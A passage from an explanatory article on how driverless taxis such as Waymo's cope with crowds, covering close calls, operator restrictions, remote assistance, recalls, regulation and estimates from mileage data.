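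The incident is weak evidence about planning among crowds, because the shoppers had not yet arrived. If anything, the car's behaviour among the stallholders was reassuring, because it hit no one and did not get stuck. But the same mistake twenty minutes later could have put the car in a crowd as dense as the one at the Lausanne farmers' market, where even a slow, padded vehicle touched people.

### Close calls

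CNN's June 2026 investigation drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos posted online. According to Maxwell's summary, these described hundreds of incidents, many in San Francisco, where residents reported close calls with cyclists and pedestrians, including schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

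A complaint that a car failed to yield to a pedestrian does not show why. The sensors may have missed her, the software may have wrongly predicted that she would wait at the kerb, or it may have predicted her path correctly and treated the gap as large enough. The last case would result from how assertive Waymo has chosen to make its cars, and better predictions would not fix it. Only Waymo has the recordings that could distinguish these causes.

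In one of the most serious cases, a cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered when she collided with its vehicles in a bike lane. The vehicles were blocking the lane, so her complaint concerns where they stopped rather than how they predicted her movements.

Close calls are also hard to count. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* describes a video in which a Cruise car accelerated towards two women and two children in a crosswalk, braked briefly and swerved around them. The incident would not appear in any crash database, because the car touched nobody. Many such events go unrecorded, according to The Frisc. Complaints, however, can make driverless cars look worse than they are, since people are more likely to film a driverless car than an ordinary driver who does the same thing.

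### How operators limit the difficulty

Driverless taxis avoid some of the hardest conditions. Waymo's cars used no freeways in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the company has restricted service in severe weather since several cars drove into floodwater. *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation* (McCarthy, December 2025) reported that a Texas school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were arriving and leaving. When Waymo enters a new city, it first carries only employees.

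At some large events, the operator can also change the street layout instead of the software. Waymo, for example, has arranged a dedicated pick-up and drop-off area with signs at the Las Vegas Raiders' stadium. This is a sensible way to serve a crowd, but it lets the cars avoid part of the problem that the cafeteria robots had to solve.

Low speed also helps. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Since nobody has published how many miles each group drove on such roads, the difference only suggests that Waymo does more of its driving on slow streets.

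The software can request help from a person when its confidence is low. In remote assistance, staff answer a question or suggest what the car should do, and the car keeps driving itself. In remote operation, a person controls the car directly. Teoh and colleagues complain that the federal crash data do not distinguish the two. If remote help fails, the taxi company sends a crew to drive or tow the car away.

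Remote assistance works best when cars need help at different times. Suppose a city has 800 cars, each needs help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, fewer than seven staff would be busy. If a festival or a power cut made each car need help every five minutes, the same fleet would keep 160 staff busy. With too few staff, cars wait in the road and block other cars, which then need help too. A crowd can overwhelm a fleet this way even if a single car would have got through with a minute's help. Retrieval crews face a similar problem because they have to reach the stalled cars through the traffic.

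### What regulators have done

Federal regulators have acted mainly on collisions and on cars driving where they should not. Waymo filed its sixth recall in June 2026, after its cars had driven into highway construction zones 13 times, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In May, it had withdrawn from highways and recalled 3,791 cars over a fault involving flooded roads that an earlier software patch had failed to fix. Earlier recalls concerned poles, gates and chains, a towed truck, and illegal behaviour around school buses, and none of the recalls was about cars stopping too much among pedestrians.

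NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported the opening of the investigation. The investigation may show how well the car allowed for children who appear suddenly, but one collision cannot show how often its planner makes the wrong choice.

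Cities and states care more about blocked streets. Since July 2026, California has let police issue notices to the companies when their cars break traffic laws, and authorities can order cars out of an area in an emergency. Officials in Los Angeles have backed penalties for driverless taxis that block traffic or emergency crews. Lurie wants companies to prove they can keep people moving at large events before they deploy there, though he apparently did not ask for a ban.

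Reporting rules do not fully address these concerns. NHTSA's order covers crashes, so companies need not report a car that blocks a crossing for ten minutes without touching anyone. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

### Do the cars already cope with crowds?

Waymo's supporters can reasonably say that its cars pass through busy crossings every day and that the robot studies made the task look harder than it is. By June 2026, the cars had driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. If they met a busy crossing only once every 10 miles, they passed through about 8 million. The best cafeteria planner failed 7% of the time in moderate crowds. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have failed more than half a million times, too often to go unnoticed.

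The fleets have therefore made the older robot studies' pessimism about ordinary city streets outdated. But signalled crossings are easier than the cafeteria in one respect, because a car that waits will usually get its turn.

Cars with a record this good could still have a serious problem with freezing. If one busy crossing in 10,000 ended in a needless stop of several minutes, Waymo would have had about 800 such stops in the Bay Area, and hardly any would have led to a crash report. The cafeteria's reactive planner had no unsafe runs either, but it made no progress once the room filled up.

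The mileage also includes too little driving in dense crowds to establish how safe the cars are there. Suppose one mile in a thousand, or 271,000 miles in total, took a car through such a crowd. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance would be 0.007. Even if crowds were 100 times as dangerous per mile, the expected number would be only 0.7, too small to stand out among seven crashes.

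Waymo could answer much of this from its own recordings. Its cars' sensors track nearby people and the gaps between them, so the company could measure how long a car waits after a usable gap opens and how that wait changes with crowd density. It could also count how often remote staff have to step in. The safety data it publishes cover crashes and miles, but not delay or crowd density.
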